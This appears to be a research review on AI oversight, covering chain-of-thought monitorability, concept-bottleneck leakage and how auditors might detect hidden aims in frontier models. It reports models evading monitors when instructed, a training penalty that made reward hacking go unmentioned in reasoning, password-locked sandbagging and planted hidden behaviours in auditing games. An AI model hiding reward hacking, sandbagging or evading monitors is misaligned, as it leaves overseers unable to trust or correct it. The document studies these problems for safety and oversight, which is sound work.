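Depth depends on which points count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over several steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the text such a model produces at each intermediate step could also count as readable. If it doesn't, the longest unread chain runs through all the steps for a block, so the depth is much greater.

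Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material and its tokens have not since come to stand for another kind of data. This rule excludes text from natural language autoencoders heavily optimised to pack hidden states into words, but it includes reasoning that becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the rule so that developers can calculate depth before training a model. A low figure therefore does not guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

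The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than a text bottleneck would. A model has to write down part of a long enough calculation, but any fact in the question can still affect the answer without being written down. Korbak and colleagues also warn that the written part of a model's reasoning may look harmless while other relevant reasoning stays in the hidden states. They leave open whether the most serious kinds of misbehaviour need long reasoning. As models learn to do more within each pass, they will need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks.

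### How much the writing reveals in practice

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to write its reasoning down and merely tending to. A model that explains an easy answer shows only the tendency, which further training can change. In July 2025, they could not determine how much of existing monitors' success was due to the need and how much to the tendency.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) proposed two ratings that a language model can assign to any piece of reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models received high ratings on difficult benchmarks. But a sound justification written after the fact would also get the top rating for coverage, so coverage is closer to a test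 of whether the written reasoning is enough to reach the output than of whether the model used it.

Guan and colleagues (2025) designed tests that compare the reasoning with the model's behaviour. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) both use these tests, which come in three types:

- An intervention test adds an outside influence to the input, such as the boss's opinion in the example above. If the influence changes the model's behaviour, a monitor has to detect it from the reasoning.
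- A process test asks the monitor to identify steps in the solution, such as the theorems that the model applied.
- An outcome-property test asks the monitor to predict some property of the final response.

In the version *The First Few Tokens Matter* describes, the monitor does not see the final answer. The score for outcome-property tests is √(sensitivity × specificity), where sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor catches and specificity is the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases but clears only 40% of innocent ones scores 0.6, and one that flags everything scores 0.

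Intervention tests come closest to measuring what the side channel carries. But their scores are averages over the influences chosen for testing, so a high score doesn't rule out an untested influence.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma got similar scores on these tests, although DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning on every one. The paper suggests that the scores may be similar because the tasks were long enough to fill many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes one after another like an ordinary model. Its authors suspect that DiffusionGemma still does some reasoning that the text doesn't show.

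In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning of its new model, Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, so it is unlikely that Astra scored lower only because it wrote less.

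The cause of the less legible reasoning is disputed. Forkast, a trade publication, attributes it to recurrent depth, a design in which the model reuses layers before it writes a token. Sheffield and colleagues consider a deeper architecture a plausible contributor but call the cause unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to publish such measurements.

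OpenAI also found that Astra could evade its monitors when instructed to. The company saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument about serial depth, since a model can do a short task in the computation between two tokens. But not finding hidden messages is weak evidence that there are none, because a reader may not recognise them.

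Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at following instructions about what its reasoning should contain or look like. Forkast reports that this controllability score rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. Controllability is a poor measure of what a monitor can detect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found, across 12 models, that the relationship between controllability and what a monitor can detect depended on the kind of instruction and the kind of test.

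### A penalty that changed the words

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The run did not produce Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

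To see how this affects a reader, suppose that half of 200 attempts initially contained a shortcut, that the number of shortcuts then rose by 26%, and that the model never mentioned a shortcut it didn't take.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| no shortcut | 100 | 74 |
| share of attempts without a mention that contain a shortcut | 10% | 38% |

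A person who saw no mention of a shortcut and concluded that none was taken would have been wrong one time in ten at the start and nearly four times in ten at the end. In this example, the number of shortcuts mentioned falls by only a tenth, so the 61% drop in hacking-related terms greatly overstates the change. A monitor that counted those terms would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

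In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change in wording. The quoted figures don't show whether the penalty also caused the additional shortcuts, which training for a high score could have produced anyway.

The accident closely resembles what joint training does to concept scores, since both change what the readable layer means. A mention of a shortcut works like a concept value of 1 for "takes a shortcut", and the penalty pushes that value toward 0. Training can reach 0 by removing either the shortcut or the mention of it. In a jointly trained concept layer, the task loss adds unnamed information to the scores, whereas this penalty removed information from the text.

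Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding that penalty keeps one training objective from directly shaping the reasoning, as independent training does for concepts. But the separation is much weaker, because reinforcement learning still rewards reasoning that leads to a high-scoring answer, and after pretraining there is usually no equivalent of a concept loss to keep words to their ordinary meaning. Korbak and colleagues add that training the final answers to look good can also affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.

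## Is leakage always a defect?

Someone who wants to know everything that influenced a prediction has good reason to treat leakage as a defect, but someone who wants an accurate model that responds to corrections may not. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argues for allowing some leakage.

Most concept lists are incomplete. For example, a classifier can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list lacks "has scales". Labelling concepts is expensive, and designers can't foresee every concept a task will need. Lists written by language models don't solve the problem, since classifiers built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If a list omits something the task needs, any accuracy beyond what the listed concepts allow must come from leakage. Removing that leakage can greatly reduce accuracy, as the experiments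 by Almudévar and colleagues showed.

### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose that the model's representation of each concept has two parts, Ĉ_i = (C̄_i, R_i). An intervention changes C̄_i and leaves R_i alone. R stands for all the R_i together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. The conditions are

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

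localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

Sufficiency means that R contains all the information in the input that helps predict the label but is missing from the true concepts. Localization means that a concept's information about the label is in the part that a person can change. In the restaurant model, suppose that ratings also depend on how long the reviewer waited for a table, which isn't on the concept list. Sufficiency requires R to record the wait. Localization fails if R also records the complaint about the bill, because that information belongs to the concept "mentions a high price".

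To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = E[ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ]

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept layer after an intervention has set every concept to its true value, so the term is the ordinary task loss with all concepts corrected.

A short proof connects this term to sufficiency. After a full correction, the label predictor receives C and R. If it is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

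H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix H(Y | C), so training can lower this minimum only by putting more information about the label into R.

There is no such proof for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga attributes it to networks' tendency to learn simple solutions, since using the true concepts that L_int supplies is simpler than encoding them again in R. In one experiment that supports this, an ordinary network trained with L_int but no concept loss became responsive to corrections of 22 chosen neurons. Those neurons also came to predict their assigned concepts, with an average AUC of 80.8% (chance is 50%).

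### The experiment with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of their usual 112 concepts. The leaky model fed 22 concept scores and 500 unlabelled activations into a linear label predictor, and its training included L_int. The comparison model had only the concept scores and used independent training, which leaves little room for leakage.

| | Non-leaky model | Leaky model with L_int |
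|---|---|---|
| species accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| average concept AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |
| top-five weights shared with a non-leaky model | 4.45 | 4.31 |

For the last row, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five largest weights for each species in two models and counted how many appeared in both lists. The 4.45 is for two non-leaky models trained from different random seeds. A leaky model trained without L_int shared only 2.01. The leaky model with L_int also improved when someone corrected its concepts. With every concept corrected, it was more accurate than the non-leaky model.

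L_int made leaky models responsive to corrections on four other image tasks, including one that kept only 9 of 85 animal concepts. On a scene dataset with about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga also tested randomly switching off 75% of the unlabelled activations during training to discourage the model from memorising individual images.

Comparing the largest weights one at a time is weaker evidence than it seems, because many small weights can together contribute more to a species' score. Five concepts, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 1, add 5 to the score. Five hundred unlabelled activations, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.05, add 25, though none would appear in the top five. These activations also have no fixed range, so a small weight can multiply a large value.

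The accuracy figures imply that the leaky model was right where the non-leaky model was wrong on at least 25.7% of the test photographs. For many of these photographs, the deciding information was probably in the 500 unnamed activations.

### What a reader can no longer reconstruct

Critics of leakage object that a person who reads a leaky model's concepts can't reconstruct its decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete concepts cause this problem with or without leakage, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But this reply doesn't clearly distinguish the prediction from the correct answer. In a non-leaky model, incomplete concepts still fully account for the prediction, even a wrong one, but they can't account for the correct answer, such as a bird's true species. In a leaky model, they don't fully account for the prediction either.

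Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the objection is unfalsifiable unless critics say what they mean by "interpretable" and how to measure it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, had already proposed a measure. Their sidechannel independence score is

SIS = E_x[ 1(y_x = ȳ_x) ]

where y_x is the model's normal prediction for input x, and ȳ_x is its prediction after the side channel's value has been replaced with one that doesn't depend on x. The function 1(·) equals 1 when the two predictions agree and 0 when they differ. A score of 0.6 means that four predictions in ten change when the side channel stops carrying information about the input.

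Debot and Marra tested five designs on photographs of faces and on sums of handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, sometimes even when the concepts were enough for the task. Penalising the difference between the two predictions raised the scores. For a linear model that classified faces as young or not, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. The largest weights moved from unlabelled neurons to concepts such as grey hair, so the model had been using its side channel far more than the task required.

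The unlabelled part can also hide shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no reliable connection to it. In conference slides for *Position*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) doubts the claims that leakage harms interventions and interpretability, but not the claim that it can lead to shortcuts or violations of privacy and fairness. The paper treats shortcuts as a legitimate concern for all deep networks.

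But sufficiency, by definition, requires the model to include shortcuts. Suppose one hospital prints a marker on its x-rays and treats more severe cases than other hospitals. The marker then helps predict severity in the training data, so the condition requires R to include it. Leakage is called "benign" because of how the model stores the extra information, whether or not the model should be using it.

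### When a correct concept makes the prediction worse

Leaked information can also interfere with corrections. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied inputs that differ from the training data, such as a noisy x-ray that a doctor can still read. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting every concept gives the label predictor the same values for a noisy image as for a clean one. A concept embedding model still uses vectors computed from the noisy image, so even with every concept corrected, its accuracy on noisy bird photographs remained well below its accuracy on clean ones.

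Their remedy reduces the leaked part when the model is unsure of a concept. Each concept's vector becomes

fixed vector + (1 − H(p))·r(x)

where r(x) is the part that depends on the input, and H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted probability p. At p = 0.5 the model drops r(x) completely, and at p = 0.9 it keeps about 53% of it. The method works only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs make the model less certain.

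Corrections can go wrong on familiar inputs too. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that a correction can do any amount of harm even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency nearly holds. In a version of its counterexample that uses restaurant reviews, praise for the food is worth 1 point and praise for the service 3, but only food is on the concept list. The model also has one unlabelled bit, which is 1 when the model's food value differs from the true service value. The label predictor can compare this bit with the food value to recover whether the review praises the service.

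Suppose that a review praises both, so the right score is 4, but the model misses the praise for the food.

| | Food value | Unlabelled bit | Inferred service value | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| after correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Changing the food value to the true one triples the error because the unlabelled bit still refers to the old value. In general, if the model gets the food value wrong with probability p and service is worth b points, correcting the food value raises the average squared error from p to b²p. Sufficiency falls short by the binary entropy of p. With p = 0.01 and b = 20, the shortfall is 0.08 bits, but the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 4.

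This proof is less damaging to the original argument than it may appear. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions can't guarantee useful interventions, because their usefulness also depends on how the label predictor uses its inputs. The predictor in the counterexample never trained on corrected concepts, and L_int would have provided that training.

The experiments on trained models are harder to rebut. Verghese and colleagues trained leaky models on each of 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 raised the average task loss by 0.0198 without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was above its starting value at some point. A doctor is unlikely to check 50 concepts for every patient, so the loss after only some corrections matters most in practice.

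The researchers added another term, which penalises any single correction that increases the loss:

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ_S∪{i} − ℓ_S) ]

Here ℓ_S is the loss after someone has corrected the concepts in the set S, and i is the next concept to correct. With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%. Accuracy hardly changed. It was 77.94% with neither term, 78.21% with L_int and 78.11% with both.

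The average harm was small. With L_int alone, the worst stage raised the loss by 0.0054, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct species by about 0.995 if the loss is the usual −ln p. Harm in individual cases could be much larger, since these figures are averages over many photographs. Harm was also greater when the concept list left out more of what the task needed, which is when leakage is most useful.

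The researchers attribute the harm partly to combinations of corrected concepts and old unlabelled values that were absent from the label predictor's training data. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a different remedy, in which a person's correction to a concept also updates the unlabelled values through a learned covariance between the two. The remedy therefore works well only if that covariance is strong enough.

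### Keeping concepts out of the unlabelled part

Another line of work tries to enforce localization by stopping the unlabelled part from repeating the concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) compared three methods in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. Decorrelation penalises covariance between the concepts and the unlabelled values. Whitening transforms all the values so that no two are correlated. Both address only linear relationships, so the third method penalises an estimate of mutual information.

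They tested each model with its own concept values, with the true values, and with values from another image chosen at random. One task was to sort everyday images into 100 classes using 20 broader categories as concepts, which alone allow at most 20% accuracy. Another was the bird task with a complete concept list.

| Unlabelled part | Objects: own | Objects: true | Objects: random | Birds: own | Birds: true | Birds: random |
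|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11% | 20% | 1% | 75% | 99% | 2% |
| unrestricted | 60% | 72% | 59% | 79% | 93% | 75% |
| decorrelation | 60% | 73% | 59% | 79% | 94% | 61% |
| whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| mutual information | 60% | 83% | 8% | 76% | 96% | 19% |

The unrestricted model would pass an ordinary intervention test, since giving it true concepts raised its accuracy on objects from 60% to 72%. But giving it another image's concepts lowered accuracy by only one point, so most of its correct answers barely depended on the displayed concepts. The label predictor in all of these models received true concepts throughout training, much as it does under L_int. That training alone evidently didn't stop the unlabelled part from duplicating the concepts.

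The mutual-information penalty made the model depend on its concepts much more, but its score fell three points on the bird task and five on a knee x-ray task. *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026) later reported that, on five image datasets, this approach restored reliance on the concepts without reducing accuracy.

Separation doesn't show what the unlabelled part contains. When the researchers replaced the mutual-information model's unlabelled values with those from another image, its accuracy on objects fell from 60% to 11%. Its predictions depended heavily on unlabelled information, which was unavoidable with only 20 categories for 100 classes. Debot and Marra argue that separation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a prediction to rest only on concepts. A separated side channel can still carry other information about the label, and a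 channel that duplicates concepts does no harm if the label predictor ignores it.

Kalampalikis and colleagues instead randomly switch off neurons in the side channel during training, to limit how much the label predictor relies on it. They measure the concepts' share of predictive performance as φ_c/(φ_c + φ_y), where φ_c is the concepts' contribution and φ_y is the side channel's. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being switched off, this share fell below their threshold once about 40% of the concepts were missing. A short concept list therefore needs a stronger restriction on the side channel.

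### Different tests for different uses

Specifying what the model is for settles much of this dispute. A doctor who uses a model to grade x-rays wants accurate grades and wants them to improve when she corrects a concept. A leaky model with 73% accuracy may well be better for her than a non-leaky one with 48%. Accuracy and response to corrections are the right things to test, as long as the tests include partial corrections and poor-quality images.

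Those tests don't show whether undisclosed information decided an output. To find out whether a model used a patient's ethnicity, an investigator needs to change the unlabelled part while holding the concepts fixed, and see whether the prediction changes. The sidechannel independence score does this for a whole test set. A leaky model can do very well on the doctor's tests and badly on this one, as the object classifier with the unrestricted side channel shows. Its higher accuracy doesn't help the investigator, because it comes from the information she can't read.

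These experiments all used images or artificial data rather than a language model, and Debot and Marra leave language to future work. Espinosa Zarlenga compares localization to the goal of sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's hidden state into features that each ideally respond to one concept. On this view, steering a language model with such a feature already uses benign leakage. The comparison is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

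Steerling-8B's concept module loses no information that could help predict the next token, but it is much less certain whether the module meets the localization condition. Its training relies on covariance penalties to keep the known concepts separate, and a penalty of that kind made almost no difference on the object images in experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues.

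## What could an auditor conclude from a bottleneck in a frontier model?

No frontier developer appears to have announced a model trained with a concept layer, so an audit of one is still hypothetical. Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as much larger than earlier language models and other systems with built-in interpretable parts. It took 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, but SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, reserves the term "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10²⁶, about 1,300 times as many. Steerling-8B's training ended with instruction tuning on example answers, while frontier developers also use extensive reinforcement learning. The effect of reinforcement learning on a large concept layer is unknown.

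The size of the concept module is unlikely to be an obstacle. It makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's.

Suppose that a developer builds such a model and uses it to review changes to a company's software. The model answers "approve" or "reject", and an auditor wants to check how it decides. The evidence needed depends on the claim:

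| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A named concept contributed to this output. | An exact split of the token scores, and a check that the concept's name is accurate |
| The named concepts account for most outputs. | The average share of the scores that comes from named concepts, over representative outputs |
| Nothing outside the named concepts affects approvals. | Tests that change everything else, or a design with no other path to the decision |
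| The model has no hidden aim. | A wide search by methods that reliably find hidden aims in other models |

### What an exact split of the scores shows

Steerling-8B's layer splits each token score exactly into contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual. Madsen and colleagues require an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention within some tolerance ξ:

|actual change in score − predicted change| ≤ ξ

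When an auditor makes a change at the concept layer and holds everything else fixed, ξ is zero. The auditor can therefore state with certainty how much a concept's value added to a token's score.

But a higher score doesn't always make a token more likely. Suppose that the concept "includes tests" adds 2.0 to the score of "approve" and 2.5 to the score of "reject". Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the concept's effect on the choice is

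k_i K_i·(W_approve − W_reject) = 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5

The concept raised the score of "approve" but lowered the odds of approval, multiplying them by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. An auditor should therefore compare how much a concept contributes to the score of each plausible answer.

The calculation doesn't establish that the concept's name is accurate either, and *Gated Concept Adapters* warns that automatically generated names can sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak. The split also doesn't show why the concept was active. If earlier layers activate "includes tests" for a change that has none, the concept's calculated contribution will still be correct, and an auditor couldn't detect the mistake from it.

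### What an average shows

An average is suitable evidence for a claim about most outputs, provided that it counts the right thing. The published measure, concept contribution, includes unknown concepts. A stricter version would be

named share = |k̂·W_y| / ( |k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y| )

In the earlier "goal" example, where concept contribution was 0.82, the named share is only 0.40.

Suppose the named share averages 0.9 over a large, representative sample of tokens. The unnamed share then averages 0.1, so it can be 0.5 or more for at most 20% of the tokens. Named concepts therefore supply most of the score contributions for at least 80% of tokens. However, most tokens in a code review are routine words, so the exceptions may include "approve" and "reject".

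### A behaviour in one token per million

Suppose that the model approves a dangerous change once in every million tokens it writes, and that the residual alone determines this approval. Each token's share lies between 0 and 1. If the behaviour alters the share for a fraction f of the tokens, the average S therefore changes by at most f:

|ΔS| ≤ f = 0.000001

An average of 0.9 would fall no lower than 0.899999. Rounding to three decimal places would hide the drop, even though a model that writes a billion tokens a day would approve about a thousand dangerous changes daily.

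Collecting more data helps very little. If the share varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.2, the auditor would need about 160 billion independent tokens to detect a shift of one millionth in the average, and would also have to know what the average would be without the behaviour. Finding a single example is easier, since a random sample of three million tokens has a 95% chance of containing at least one. But someone would still have to recognise it, and a behaviour with a specific trigger might never occur in the test data. An exact split doesn't solve this either, because it covers only the tokens the auditor examines.

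To test whether anything besides the named concepts affects approvals, the auditor can hold those concepts fixed and replace everything else. If no decision changes in n independent tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of such changes is below about 3/n. Three thousand unchanged decisions would put this limit at about 0.1%, but lowering it to one in a million would take three million. The limit applies only to inputs like the ones tested.

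A strict bottleneck can give a stronger guarantee for a narrow decision. If the final stage receives only ten hard concepts, each 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and the auditor can check the decision for every one, although errors in the ten values can still carry information. For a frontier model, a strict bottleneck is therefore more practical around one important decision than around everything the model writes.

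Even this design could not rule out a hidden aim. Suppose the model secretly favours code from one supplier, and its earlier layers raise the value of "includes tests" whenever that supplier wrote the change. Named concepts would still account for the whole decision. Steerling-8B's concept list has a category for alignment, alongside content, tone and demographics. An auditor could watch the alignment concepts, but a model can pursue an aim without activating a concept that describes it. No set of recorded outputs can establish that a model has no hidden aim, because that claim also covers situations nobody has tested.

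### A sequence of tests

An auditor with full access could run the following tests in order. The early tests check for specific leaks, and the last measures whether the whole sequence works.

1. Replace soft concepts with hard ones. In a classifier, the auditor rounds each concept value, as Skirzyński and colleagues did, and a drop in accuracy counts against the model. In a model that writes text, rounding could also remove legitimate information about how strongly a concept applies. The auditor can instead take pairs of code changes that people label identically on every relevant concept, and exchange their concept scores. If the decisions then follow some unnamed property, such as the author's nationality, the scores are leaking it.

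2. Remove the side channel. Deleting the unknown concepts and residual everywhere would ruin the model's grammar, so the auditor replaces them only where the model writes its decision, using values from another code change. Suppose that the named concepts favour approval by 1.5 and everything else favours rejection by 4.0. If the replacement values favour approval by 0.5, the decision switches from "reject" to "approve". Frequent reversals count against the model, because they show that unnamed information is deciding the outcome.

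3. Train non-linear probes on the unnamed part. The probes try to detect both the named concepts and sensitive properties, and the auditor tests them on texts from a different source. High accuracy counts against the claim that the layer separates named from unnamed information. To find out whether the model uses the information, the auditor should check whether changing it also changes decisions. Low accuracy is only weak evidence of absence.

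4. Paraphrase any text that passes between stages. An unrelated model rewrites the text, people confirm that the meaning is the same, and the next stage starts afresh from the new version. The auditor also reruns that stage on the original text to measure random variation. If 2% of decisions change on a rerun and 12% change after paraphrasing, the difference counts against the model. This test misses information carried by the choice of details, as the experiments on captions and stories suggest.

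5. Repeat the tests after each training stage, on the same inputs. Any clear deterioration counts against the model, even if an earlier version passed. Steerling-8B's measured overlap between known and unknown concepts, for example, rose during instruction tuning.

6. Run the sequence on copies of the model with deliberately planted behaviours. Another team plants the behaviours and also supplies harmless copies with odd habits. If the auditors miss planted behaviours or accuse harmless copies, a clean result on the real model means little.

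Repeating the tests would be especially important after reinforcement learning that targets the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a model for the concepts it uses to decide, as well as for what it writes. If a developer penalised a concept such as "evades oversight", the model might stop evading oversight, or it might continue to do so and represent the behaviour through unnamed concepts. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning carried a similar risk.

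Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason not to wait for the finished model. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before releasing it.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers have already run blind audits of ordinary language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess.

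An automated investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows its success rate with ordinary chat alone and with some of the additional tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
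| making the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| steering the model's internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most effective tools didn't use the model's internal states. Tools that did use them raised the average success rate on some of the easier models to 46.9%, from 40.2% with chat alone, but made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations. Sparse autoencoders, which resemble a concept layer but are fitted after training, helped little on any type of model.

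One possible reason is that the autoencoder tool analysed activations from only 50 generic prompts, and a behaviour with a specific trigger might not appear in any of them. A concept layer would have the same weakness if the auditor tested it on the wrong inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which revealed useful evidence did not always help the investigator. Sometimes it barely used the tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or didn't guess correctly from it. An auditor who had to read up to 160 concept contributions for every token could have similar trouble.

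Even a better success rate would leave considerable doubt. If one model in ten has a hidden aim, and an audit detects 58% of those models with no false alarms, a model that passes still has about a 4.5% chance (0.042/0.942) of having a hidden aim. A real audit would probably be less reassuring, because the investigator in AuditBench knew that every model had something to find.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also tested for false alarms. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The 2025 game by Marks and colleagues that inspired this one did not include harmless models designed to cause false alarms.

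A second team spent 160 person-hours reading outputs, varying prompts and applying probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Probes correctly detected deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the distracting habits. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But this training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team ended with two of the five models classified correctly.

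These results come from one team and a handful of models. Taylor and colleagues also point out that real sandbagging might be easier or harder to find than behaviour controlled by a password.

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also requires access to training. It uses the suspect model's activations and a separate reference model fine-tuned for each suspect. It examines the final token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so it could miss a behaviour that begins only during the answer. The paper acknowledges that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally.

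No published audit of this kind appears to have used a language model with a concept layer. The nearest case is *CAT* (2024), in which people inspected concept bottleneck models and struggled to find the triggers planted in them.

### The access that outside evaluators had in late 2026

The tests need different kinds of access. An auditor needs the model's internal values to split scores or apply probes. Replacing the side channel also requires permission to change those values while the model runs. A paraphrase test requires only the ability to edit the text between stages. Repeating the tests across training requires saved copies of the model from each stage, and planting behaviours requires permission and computing power to train new copies. Anyone can attempt most of these tests on Steerling-8B, because Guide Labs has released the finished models. The developer of a closed frontier model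 decides which tests an auditor can run.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Such access could be enough to read and change a model's internal values, although employees at a large company don't automatically have permission to retrain its best model.

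An auditor may also be unable to publish the evidence for its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, not about hidden aims. An audit of a concept layer after each training stage could face similar redactions, because Anthropic lists training information as commercially sensitive. Outsiders might then learn that a model had passed without seeing the results they would need to check this.

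OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors and set rules for on-site work and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader project, in which six people will spend four months studying models during training, evaluation and internal use. One of their questions is whether reasoning about subverting oversight would be detectable, which is close to asking what a reader could miss in a model's written reasoning.

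If the Apollo team works full time, it will have nearly 4,000 person-hours, compared with 240 for the auditors in the sandbagging game. Its access follows "scoped rules", but OpenAI has agreed that the team may publicly explain the limits on its work. Readers could therefore tell a test that found nothing from one the evaluators couldn't run.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

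### The case for a partly explained model

The best argument for a concept layer is that it gives an auditor a smaller, measured part of the model to investigate. A behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens barely changes an average, but a ranking might reveal it. Suppose the auditor sorts three million tokens by the share of the score that comes from the residual and reads the top 0.1%, which is 3,000 tokens. If the dangerous approvals depend almost entirely on the residual, and few ordinary tokens do, the approvals will be near the top of the list.

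A behaviour that runs through unknown concepts or leaky named ones would not stand out in that ranking, and training that shrinks the residual could move information into those concepts. The auditor could make a second ranking based on all the unnamed contributions, but it would contain many more ordinary tokens. Either ranking could reveal the behaviour only if it occurs in the sample. The bottleneck still helps, because in an ordinary model the auditor would first have to separate explained from unexplained contributions with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

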